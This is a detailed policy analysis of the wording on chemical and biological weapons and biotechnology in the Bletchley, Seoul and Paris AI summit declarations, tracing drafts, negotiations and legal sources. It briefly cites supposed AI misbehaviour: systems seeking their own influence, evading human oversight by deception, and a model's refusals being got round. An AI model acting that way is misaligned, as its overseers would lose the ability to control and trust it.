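# What the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summit declarations said about weapons of mass destruction

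## The three summits and how their declarations are made

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared at Bletchley Park in England that they were especially concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in fields such as biotechnology. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU mentioned chemical and biological weapons in their statement. The statement from the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, mentioned neither biotechnology nor weapons.

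This wording reflects a worry that a capable AI model could help a person or group make a weapon they could not have made alone. The worry mainly concerns frontier AI, the summits' term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. None of the three texts is a treaty, and none contains the phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

### The summits

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Shortly beforehand, Bloomberg reported that organisers expected about 100 people, including company executives and researchers (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). The main text is the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) announced on the first day as an agreement that included the United States and China. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. According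 to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with ten technology companies, and did not include China. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024.

The British wanted a follow-up meeting every six months, and the second summit came roughly on schedule. South Korea and the United Kingdom ran it together on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, co-chaired a virtual session of leaders, as Yang (2024) reported in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*. Leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration there, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. On the second day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. All three documents appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries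 attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The passage on chemical and biological weapons is only in the ministers' text, not in the better-known Seoul Declaration.

France and India co-chaired the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was much larger, and the final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), refers to participants from over 100 countries. The agenda was also wider. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Heads of state and government were to attend on one of the two days. *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*, in Hürriyet Daily News, named the US vice president, JD Vance, and the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing,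 among those expected. The main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement). *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed it. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

A note attached to the Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no such sentence, but they are consistent with that approach because neither covers military uses of AI. Where the summit texts mention weapons, they treat them as a matter of misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person or group.

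### From draft to final text

The host of a summit drafts the declaration and sends it to the invited governments. They comment, officials adjust the wording, and they normally settle it before any minister arrives. The best public record of these steps comes from the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs the member governments' approval before it can endorse a summit text for the Union. Those governments meet in the Council of the EU, whose secretariat records each stage. No comparable records seem to be public for the other participants.

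For Bletchley, Milligan and Deutsch saw a draft dated 16 October 2023 and a second paper that gave 25 October as the target for final wording. The organisers appear to have met that target. An entry in the Austrian Parliament's public register of EU papers, *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), is for a "final version of the communiqué" dated 25 October. On 27 October the member states' ambassadors decided to put this version to a written vote. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) asked each government to answer "YES or NO" by five in the afternoon on 30 October, and to send any statement of its own at the same time. All voted in favour two days before the summit opened, as the Council secretariat recorded in *End of written procedure* (2023). In this vote, governments could accept or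 reject the text but not amend it. Much of the bargaining over single words probably took place between 16 and 25 October, although earlier drafts may have circulated.

Preparations for Seoul were more hurried. The Commission learned only "at a late stage" that the organisers wanted governments to sign documents, according to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). It therefore merged two steps that the EU normally takes separately. On 8 May 2024 it showed national officials the drafts and invited written comments. Five days later it submitted revised versions that took account of the comments. The secretariat also proposed letting officials adapt the texts before the summit, so long as this did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". The version of 13 May may therefore differ from the one that ministers agreed on 22 May.

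The Paris declaration took longest. The Commission announced its intention to take part on 19 November 2024, and the Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. National officials then discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the Commission submitted a final version on 4 February. The written vote opened the next day. The Council extended the deadline twice before every delegation approved the text on the evening of 6 February. Its second *End of written procedure* (2025) records these events but gives no reason for the extensions.

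Approval in Brussels covers only the EU. Every other government decides for itself and can refuse up to the last moment, but the rest can still go ahead. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris declaration. MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) that the ministers' agreement in Seoul did not include China.

### Why governments bargain over non-binding words

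The Council papers class all these texts as non-binding instruments. Such an instrument expresses governments' political intentions but creates no legal duties. If a government ignores it, no court can order it to comply and no other state gains a legal claim.

Governments treat the wording as a commitment of sorts, even though it is not legally binding. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in case C-660/13, that the Commission could not sign even a non-binding agreement with Switzerland without the Council's prior approval, because the decision to sign was itself a policy choice. The EU wrote its current rules on non-binding instruments in response. *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), in the Austrian register, links those rules to the Bletchley text. Before Paris, Italy voted in favour but added a written statement reserving the right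 to decide later whether to join a proposed "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Too few details were available, and Italy wanted to avoid appearing to have promised something.

One reason for such care is that people judge each declaration by the promises in earlier ones. In Seoul, ministers said they would work on thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which a frontier model would count as posing a severe risk, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. When a draft of the Paris statement leaked without any thresholds, *Leaked*, an article on the news site Transformer, criticized the governments for the omission and quoted experts who did the same.

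The caution also shows in the texts. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, qualifies undertakings five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Two other passages allow for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". These qualifications make strong nouns easier to accept. A government that promises to consider a danger "as appropriate" gives up very little, so naming a weapon in a summit text carries almost no legal burden, though it may have political consequences.

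### The weapons terms and the law behind them

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Officials often prefer the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which covers dangerous materials as well as finished weapons.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Most biotechnology is dual-use. For example, the methods a laboratory uses to study a virus for a vaccine can also help someone make the virus more dangerous. A government that expresses concern about "biotechnology" may therefore have weapons in mind, or accidents, or both. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a state's authority, such as a terrorist organisation. The Seoul ministers wrote only about non-state actors, so their passage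 on weapons does not address a government that uses AI in its own weapons programme.

In the same paragraph they cited three existing instruments, all of which do create legal duties:

- The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, open for signature since 1972, binds the states that have joined it. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them as weapons.
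- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 binds its member states, which include nearly every country. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, obliges them to destroy any they hold, and gives an international body the power to inspect.
- UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, binds every member of the United Nations, including those outside the two conventions. It forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and obliges states to outlaw and control such activity at home.

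All three instruments place duties on states. Those duties apply to private individuals and AI companies through the national laws that the instruments require states to pass.

The two conventions bind only their members, so a group of governments cannot simply reaffirm them as common obligations. Israel agreed to the Seoul text, but at the time it had signed but not ratified the chemical convention and had not joined the biological one. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the conventions "in accordance with each state's obligations", which a state outside a convention can accept without taking on anything new. It is unknown whether anyone added the phrase for Israel's sake.

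### How much of the drafting is public

The final texts are easy to find, but the earlier versions mostly are not.

| Version | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, 16 October 2023 | Extracts, in Milligan and Deutsch |
| Bletchley, 25 October 2023 | Title and date, in the Austrian Parliament's register |
| Seoul, 8 May 2024 | Only the fact that drafts existed, from the Council of the EU |
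| Seoul, 13 May 2024 | Title and date, in a further entry of the Austrian register |
| Paris, 30 January 2025 | Full text, in Transformer |
| Paris, 7 February 2025 | Full text, from the Council of the EU |

Another Austrian entry, *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), lists the ministers' statement under the marking LIMITE. The Council of the EU explains in its guidelines that LIMITE restricts distribution but is not a security classification. Marked documents remain subject to the EU's law on public access, so the Seoul text of 13 May may still be released. It would show whether the weapons passage was already in it nine days before the ministers met, but probably not who had asked for the passage.

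The record is fullest for Paris, because the leaked draft can be compared with a second version, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from three days before the summit. The two differ in little more than one sentence on governance and the note about civil uses, and neither mentions weapons. Other Paris drafts also reached the press. Hersey (2025) wrote in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that ambitions were shrinking on human rights, jobs and the environment. No earlier draft that mentions weapons has surfaced.

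Almost none of the comments that governments sent back are public. In a rare exception, Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted the Bletchley approach to match the EU's own AI legislation, with attention to misuse in cyber-attacks and to the loss of control over advanced systems. Those requests did not concern biology or chemistry. No public document identifies the government that proposed, resisted or removed the wording on those subjects. Claims about who wanted which word are therefore mostly inferences from the dates of the versions, the changes between them, and what each government said elsewhere.

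## Bletchley, 2023: from "dangerous" to "harmful", and the choice of "biotechnology"

The reporters Milligan and Deutsch quoted extracts from a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October 2023. Negotiators replaced the word "dangerous" in every quoted passage before governments published the final text on 1 November. They do not appear to have removed any mention of weapons, and both versions express concern about biotechnology.

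### Timetable and signatories

The draft could still change when Milligan and Deutsch reported on it on 19 October, but British officials were close to a final version. They appear to have settled the wording by their target date of 25 October, and the EU's approval was then close to a formality. Member states' ambassadors dealt with the communiqué on 27 October as a "non-discussion item", according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2023). The written vote ended on 30 October, and the UK published the declaration on 1 November.

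In his main speech on the summit, on 26 October, Sunak promised to "push hard to agree the first ever international statement" on the nature of AI risks (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). By then the wording was probably settled, but governments still had to accept it.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU did so. The declaration carries no signatures, only a list under the words "The countries represented were":

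- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- The Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

This was an unusually mixed group for a text on AI. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that nine of the countries, including China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, did not belong to the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the Global Partnership on AI, the three bodies where governments had done most of their earlier work on the subject.

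### "Dangerous" goes and "catastrophic" stays

The table shows the quoted extracts next to the corresponding passages of the final text. Milligan and Deutsch attributed some of their quotations to "the draft and other documents", so a few phrases in the middle column may come from accompanying papers. The draft is the more likely source, because the final text follows these phrases so closely.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text |
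|---|---|---|
| Source of the worst harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Scale of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Specialised AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Systems for which developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
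| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| Rank of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" | "potential intentional misuse" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
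| General principle | AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

"Dangerous" occurs four times in the extracts and nowhere in the final text. The phrases that replaced it differ in meaning as well as tone. AI safety researchers use "dangerous capability" to mean an ability that makes a model hazardous in itself, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Developers can test for such an ability before anyone is harmed. "Capabilities that cause harm" more naturally describes abilities that have already caused harm. A model's "most significant capabilities" could be beneficial, such as finding new medicines. Governments that accepted the draft's phrase would have agreed that some capabilities are dangerous, and could then have expected to be asked which ones and who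 should be allowed to have them.

Some of the changes don't weaken the text. "Serious" is, if anything, stronger than "significant", and the drafters may have chosen it only because they had just moved "significant" to the end of the same sentence to replace "dangerous". They also kept "catastrophic", which Milligan and Deutsch had put at the top of their story as the label Sunak wanted other countries to accept. They kept intentional misuse too, but gave it less prominence among the risks. In the draft, misuse and loss of control were the source of the most significant risks at the frontier. In the final text, substantial risks "may" arise from them, and other risks might be just as large.

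The passage on loss of control changed most. The draft described AI systems that might pursue influence for themselves at the expense of human control. The final text describes an unintended problem of "alignment with human intent", which a reader could take for an engineering fault. Supporters of the draft wording could still accept this, because "alignment" is the technical name for the problem they had in mind, and sceptics could accept it because they no longer had to endorse a scenario in which machines seek power.

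"Must" became "should" and "clear" became "appropriate", as routinely happens when many governments negotiate a text. These changes have little to do with danger, which is a reason not to look for a single motive behind all the edits.

The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), summarised the passage on developers' responsibility with the draft's exact phrase, "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous frontier AI capabilities". Either the press office worked from an old version or British officials still preferred the stronger adjective. Either way, it is a sign that the British were not the ones who wanted "dangerous" removed.

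It is not known who had "dangerous" changed to "harmful", but China is one possibility. On 17 October, a day after the date on the draft, the US Department of Commerce tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing protested, according to Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. A government under such restrictions has a reason not to agree that certain AI capabilities are dangerous, because that would help to justify the restrictions. However, no public document connects the restrictions to the change in wording. There is also slight evidence against a Chinese objection, because Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a summit roundtable whose published summary includes a warning that nobody can withdraw an openly released model "with dangerous capabilities". But Zeng was there as a scientist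 and the British published the summary, so the Chinese government may still have objected to the phrase elsewhere.

### "Biotechnology" was already in the draft

Milligan and Deutsch wrote that the British draft outlined particular concerns about AI's impact "on cybersecurity and biotechnology". This is their paraphrase, and the draft's own sentence is not public. It seems unlikely that they toned down a blunter sentence, because their story was about alarming language in the draft, and a reference to biological weapons would have suited it well.

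The public record therefore does not show that anyone cut a weapons term. The host seems to have proposed the mild word from the start. But the draft that officials considered nearly final may not have been the first one they sent out, and governments might have objected to stronger wording in September or early October.

The British had used stronger language in their own papers. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a note on the summit's scope issued in September, defined misuse as the first of two main concerns, and its examples included a bad actor who uses AI "in biological or cyber-attacks". The draft declaration a few weeks later covered the same two subjects, but it named them only as fields and mentioned neither attacks nor a bad actor. If anyone softened the language on biology, it most likely happened when British officials turned their own agenda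 into a text for 28 countries to accept.

### What governments agreed to

The sentence in the final text begins, "We are especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and then adds cases where frontier AI may "amplify risks such as disinformation".

"Such risks" refers back two sentences, to the substantial risks that may arise from intentional misuse or from unintended issues of control. The sentence about biotechnology therefore covers both a terrorist who uses a model to help make a pathogen and an AI system that runs laboratory experiments and does something its operators never intended. Reading "biotechnology" as a euphemism for biological weapons leaves out the control risks, although the host probably cared more about misuse.

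In this sentence the governments named a field of activity, biotechnology, but no weapon, actor or act. They did not say whether they were worried about amateurs, organised groups or states. The choice of "biotechnology" is more noticeable because it is paired with "cybersecurity". Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers against attack, so the word implies an attacker, whereas biotechnology is an industry that makes vaccines, crops and enzymes. The matching term for biology is "biosecurity", which the British used in the programme for the roundtable on misuse.

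The list omits chemical, nuclear and radiological dangers. The words "domains such as" leave it open, so a government could later argue that chemistry belonged on it, but no other government had agreed to that. The absence of nuclear weapons is fairly easy to understand, because the main obstacle to building one is getting fissile material, which a language model cannot supply. The omission of chemistry is more surprising, because British ministers and officials regularly mentioned chemical and biological weapons together that autumn. Any term that covered both would have had to be broader than "biotechnology" or refer to weapons.

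In the declaration's next sentence, the governments attributed the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" to the capabilities of AI models in general, not specifically to biotechnology. Readers naturally connect such harm with biotechnology, since an engineered epidemic is an obvious example of a catastrophe, but a government could agree to both sentences while believing that the risk in biotechnology was modest.

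Concern about biology may also explain the clause on "specific narrow AI", meaning systems built for one kind of task. The declaration is mostly about general-purpose models, and this clause extends it to narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Models trained on genetic or protein sequences are among the clearest candidates, but the clause gives no examples, so this reading too is an inference.

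The declaration mentions biotechnology once, as a concern, but makes no specific promise about it, and the agenda for future work has no item on it. Governments undertook to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies in response. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". These provisions could cover biological misuse, but a government could honour them without addressing it.

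### What the same governments said elsewhere that week

The delegates at Bletchley could have used plainer language. On 26 October, a day after the date of the final version, Sunak said that if the world got this wrong, AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He drew on three papers that his government had just published. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes one of them as a report on the risks of generative AI up to 2025, based partly on intelligence assessments. According to a passage of that report quoted by the trade news site Just Drinks, the technology could be used to gather knowledge for attacks by violent non-state actors, "including for chemical, biological and radiological weapons".

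President Biden's executive order of 30 October was more explicit still. It covered, among others, models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CSIS noted that the order was general on most subjects but specific on biology, requiring developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data to report to the government at a lower computing threshold than other developers. Around the same time, the G7 released a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, one of several initiatives that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) linked to the approaching summit. The code's list of risks for companies to assess includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All seven G7 members attended the Bletchley summit, as did the EU, which takes part in the G7's work.

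The closest comparison comes from a summit roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI, chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's minister for innovation, on 1 November, the day of the declaration. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the latest systems, "GPT4 and equivalents", made it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks". The examples were cyberattacks and "designing biological or chemical weapons".

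This passage contains almost everything that is missing from the declaration: a weapon, an actor, an act, a mention of chemistry, and an estimate of the size of the effect, which is low. The declaration refers to "catastrophic" harm but names no weapon. The roundtable's summary is about systems that people could already use, whereas the declaration is mainly about what AI might do in future. The summary also predicts that the danger will increase, because models are very likely to become more capable and more accessible to bad actors.

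The UK published the summary as chair of the summit and said it was not a UK policy document. It had discussed the points with the roundtable chairs, but no government had to approve the summary. The summary is good evidence that participants discussed biological and chemical weapons on the first day, but no evidence that any particular country agreed with the assessment. The speech, the British papers and the executive order each needed one government's consent, and the G7 code needed that of a small group of allies. The declaration needed the consent of all 28 countries and the EU, and it is the only text in the set without a weapons term.

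### Why such a mild word?

That pattern suggests the breadth of the group influenced the wording. Commentators and officials have offered, or could offer, several more specific reasons, which the documents support to different degrees.

China is the obvious candidate. Its agreement was the host's main diplomatic achievement, and it did not join the countries that accepted the weapons wording at Seoul six months later. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit as Sunak's representative, gave some support to this view in a later ChinaTalk interview, *Matt Clifford*. He distinguished a global layer of the summit from one among Western countries, and recalled that the British had always expected the global layer to be "thin". A team that expected this would have had good reason to begin with wording that nobody was likely to refuse. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer,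 but it's a solid start*, also partly attributed the lack of firm commitments to a compromise among rivals.

There is no sign, however, that China objected to a reference to weapons. Clifford had found talks in Beijing easier than he expected, and his hosts at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, used the term CBRN in their own presentation on AI risk. In the parts of his speech that Henshall reported, the Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, defended the open release of AI models and insisted that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, but raised no objection about weapons. China had also long since joined the convention against biological weapons. CSIS thought for similar reasons that agreement on biological dangers "should be reasonably easy to reach", although it wrongly stated that every country at Bletchley belonged to the convention, which Israel had not joined.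 The British may have anticipated an objection that nobody had made. That would fit Clifford's account, but he did not mention the word "biotechnology" or explain how his team had chosen it.

A different argument, with a weakness in its logic, is that developing countries want biotechnology for medicine and farming and might resist language that treats it as a weapon. A government that wanted to protect its biotechnology industry from suspicion should have preferred "biological weapons", which casts no doubt on vaccines or seeds, to the agreed sentence, which marks out the whole field as a cause of special concern. The general concern of developing countries is well documented. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants raised the position of countries that have little access to the technology behind AI but will feel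 its effects, and that many participants wanted its benefits to be widely available. The declaration itself has passages on health, food security and the "development gap". However, none of this material concerns biotechnology in particular.

The state of the evidence is a better-documented reason for caution. The roundtable on misuse concluded that existing models had only a slight effect. CSIS reported at the time that RAND, an American research organisation, was still studying whether language models gave would-be makers of biological weapons anything that an ordinary internet search did not. According to the chair's summary, participants had a range of views on which risks to prioritise and noted that future decisions needed "appropriate evidence". The countries present welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned the Canadian computer scientist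 Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the most important difficulty at Bletchley was "the lack of consensus about what the challenges are". He considered easier access to biological weapons a future problem.

This explains the declaration's hedges, such as "potential" and "may", better than it explains the choice of the noun "biotechnology". Governments willing to write "catastrophic" on incomplete evidence could have written "potential misuse to develop biological weapons" on the same evidence. The White House, the G7 and Sunak all mentioned weapons while making clear that they were describing a possibility.

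Assessments have since become firmer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, now says that advanced AI "may substantially reduce" the barriers to using specialised biological software. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that AI could do this without advancing biology, by helping people with less expertise to choose the right tool, fix errors and interpret results. British ministers have also come to speak more plainly on the subject. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said that its AI Security Institute's work includes research on AI that could "help users develop chemical and biological weapons". A drafter in 2023 had much less evidence to cite, though there was enough for the prime minister to make the same claim in a speech.

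The last explanation is that the breadth of "biotechnology" was useful in itself, because the field is dual-use. The declaration's wording supports this more directly than any of the other explanations. "Such risks" covers both misuse and loss of control, and the name of a field fits both better than "biological weapons", which would have fitted loss of control badly. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, published on 25 October, also supports this explanation. Its chapter on misuse has three headings, "Dual Use Science", cyber and disinformation, where the declaration lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and disinformation. British officials evidently thought about misuse in terms of fields, and they probably used the same arrangement in the draft but narrowed "dual use science" to biotechnology. That would also explain the loss of chemistry, which the broader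 heading could have included.

A broad term also had a diplomatic advantage, because a government worried about terrorists and one worried about laboratory accidents could both accept the sentence without settling which danger was greater. None of the negotiators appears to have said publicly that this was the intention.

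## Seoul, May 2024: the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons

Paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) says that severe risks "could be posed" by a model's potential capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons or their "means of delivery". Six months earlier at Bletchley, governments had expressed concern about biotechnology without mentioning a weapon, an actor or an act.

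Some of these phrases determine how firmly the ministers committed themselves, and others determine which cases they had in mind. A word can make the sentence sound stronger while narrowing what it covers.

### How firmly the ministers spoke

The paragraph's main verb is "recognize". In diplomatic texts, a government that recognises something accepts it as true without saying how much it matters or promising to act. "Note" would have been weaker, because a government can note a claim without agreeing with it. "Are concerned" would have added a judgement, and "undertake to prevent" a promise. The Seoul ministers described the danger more specifically than the Bletchley governments, but in a cooler tone than Bletchley's "especially concerned".

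"Could be posed" expresses a possibility, so a government may accept that a model gives terrorists some real help and still deny that the risk is severe. "Are posed" would have been a finding about models that existed in May 2024, and there was little evidence for that. "Would be posed" would have defined any model with the capability as a severe risk. The ministers did use "would" in paragraph 1.2, which refers to thresholds at which risks "would be severe".

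The word "potential" adds a second hedge to "could", and it is ambiguous. It may refer to abilities that future models might have, or to abilities that an existing model has but testers have not yet drawn out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with hidden abilities more precisely, covering models that perform dangerous tasks well or "could be easily modified" to do so (Federal Register, 2023).

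The phrase "model or system" broadens what the sentence covers. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it, which may include search tools, laboratory software or filters. Because the ministers named both, a developer could not argue that the model was harmless and helped an attacker only when someone connected it to other tools.

By using the word "capability", the Seoul ministers returned to an idea that the Bletchley negotiators had played down when they removed the phrase "dangerous capabilities". In the first sentence of paragraph 1.3, the ministers wrote of defining and measuring "capabilities that could pose severe risks", which means much the same, though they did not restore the word "dangerous".

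That first sentence also includes the phrase "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Mitigations are measures a developer adds to make a model safer, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may therefore still pose a severe risk in the ministers' sense, if it could answer well once someone got round the refusals. Similarly, a model met the executive order's definition even if the developer supplied it with safeguards.

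### Which cases the sentence covers

"Meaningfully" excludes trivial help, such as facts that anyone can find as easily in a library or with a search engine. Without the word, the sentence would have covered almost any model that can answer questions about chemistry, and few governments would have called that a severe risk. But the ministers did not say how to measure meaningful help. They left open whether to compare a model's users with people who have the internet, textbooks or an older model, and how much faster or more successful the users would have to be.

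Biden's executive order used narrower wording, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", which covers only large effects on people without expertise. The ministers' wording in Seoul also covers a group that already includes a trained scientist and uses a model to solve a problem that has held it up.

The term "non-state actors" narrows the sentence the most. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If the ministers meant the same, the term covers a lone individual, a company, a sect, an armed group and even a government scientist who works on a weapon without authority, but not a state's own weapons programme. "Terrorists" would have been narrower still, and would have raised the question of who counts as one, since UN members have never agreed on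 a general definition.

The UK government's press release from the last day of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, summarised the passage differently. Its main text refers to "malicious actors", a phrase that includes hostile governments, although the notes at the end quote the agreed words correctly. The difference may only be a press officer's attempt at plain English, but anyone who relies on the main text will think that ministers agreed to more than they did.

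The four acts run from the first research to the attack. Development includes research and design, and production means making the weapon. Acquisition means getting it from someone else or, on a looser reading, getting the materials. The words "in advancing" mean that a model's help with one step counts, even if the group never finishes. The ministers left out possession, storage, transport and transfer. This makes little difference, because a group that possesses a weapon must already have made or acquired it, but the sentence may not cover a smuggler who carries a weapon for other people.

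"Chemical or biological weapons" adds chemistry, which the Bletchley governments had not mentioned, and excludes lawful biotechnology. Bletchley's term, "biotechnology", had cast suspicion on the whole industry. The new wording also excludes accidents, since an AI system that makes a dangerous organism by mistake has not helped anyone build a weapon.

By including "means of delivery", the ministers covered a model that helps a group spread an agent but not make it. The Security Council defines the term narrowly, as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use". A small group would be more likely to adapt equipment made for another purpose, which might not meet that definition. The definition applies only to Resolution 1540, so the ministers could have meant the term in its ordinary, broader sense, but they did not say which sense they intended.

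It is also unclear whether the sentence covers specialised biological models. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI included a clause on "specific narrow AI", which could include models trained on genetic or protein sequences. The Seoul ministers wrote only of "frontier AI models or systems" and did not define the term. They acknowledged the achievements of Bletchley in their preamble, so they may have meant the same definition. Biden's order had explicitly covered such biological models. It set a reporting threshold of 10^23 computing operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10^26 for general models.

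### Words in common with Resolution 1540 and the conventions

In the next sentence, the ministers cited Resolution 1540, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The table compares the sentence on chemical and biological weapons with the main prohibitions and definitions in those three instruments.

| Seoul wording | Resolution 1540 | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
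|---|---|---|---|
| "meaningfully assist" | Bans "any form of support" by states; requires laws against assisting | Bans assistance "in any way" to states, groups of states or international organisations | Bans assistance "in any way" to "anyone" |
| "non-state actors" | Same term, with a definition | No such term | No such term |
| "development" | "develop" | "develop" | "develop" |
| "production" | "manufacture"; "production" in one definition | "produce" | "produce" |
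| "acquisition" | "acquire" | "otherwise acquire" | "otherwise acquire" |
| "use" | "use" | Absent from the basic ban | "use" |
| "means of delivery" | Same term, with a definition | Same term | Munitions, devices and related equipment |

The biological convention does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. This gap is less important because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited their use in war, and because the convention's members have declared since 1996 that its ban effectively covers use.

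The Seoul wording is closest to Resolution 1540. The phrase "as well as their means of delivery" appears word for word in the first clause of the resolution's preamble. One of the resolution's definitions covers materials that could be used for the "design, development, production or use" of weapons and their means of delivery, which includes three of the ministers' four acts in the same order. The ministers also cited the resolution immediately afterwards, so somebody involved in the drafting had it in mind. It is reasonable to infer that they borrowed from it deliberately, but these are stock phrases in non-proliferation diplomacy and an official could have written them from habit.

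Biden's order is another possible source. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report test results on whether their models lowered the barrier to "the development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors". This wording shares three of the Seoul paragraph's four acts and the same actor. The two texts also chose similar dangers. The order's definition of a high-risk model, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three examples: help with weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight by deception. The Seoul ministers covered the first in paragraph 1.3 and the third in paragraph 1.4. They omitted cyberattacks, although the Bletchley sentence had listed cybersecurity before biotechnology.

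The United States agreed to the Seoul text and had an obvious interest in wording that matched its own policy, but no public document shows that American officials supplied it. President Trump rescinded the order, the possible source of the wording, on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), three weeks before the Paris summit.

The word "meaningfully" has no counterpart in the three legal instruments the ministers cited, which ban any amount of assistance. A total ban makes sense for people and governments that choose to help someone get a weapon. A company that releases a general-purpose model usually has no such intention, but its model will give a little help with almost anything, including chemistry. The ministers therefore needed a way to distinguish dangerous help from ordinary usefulness.

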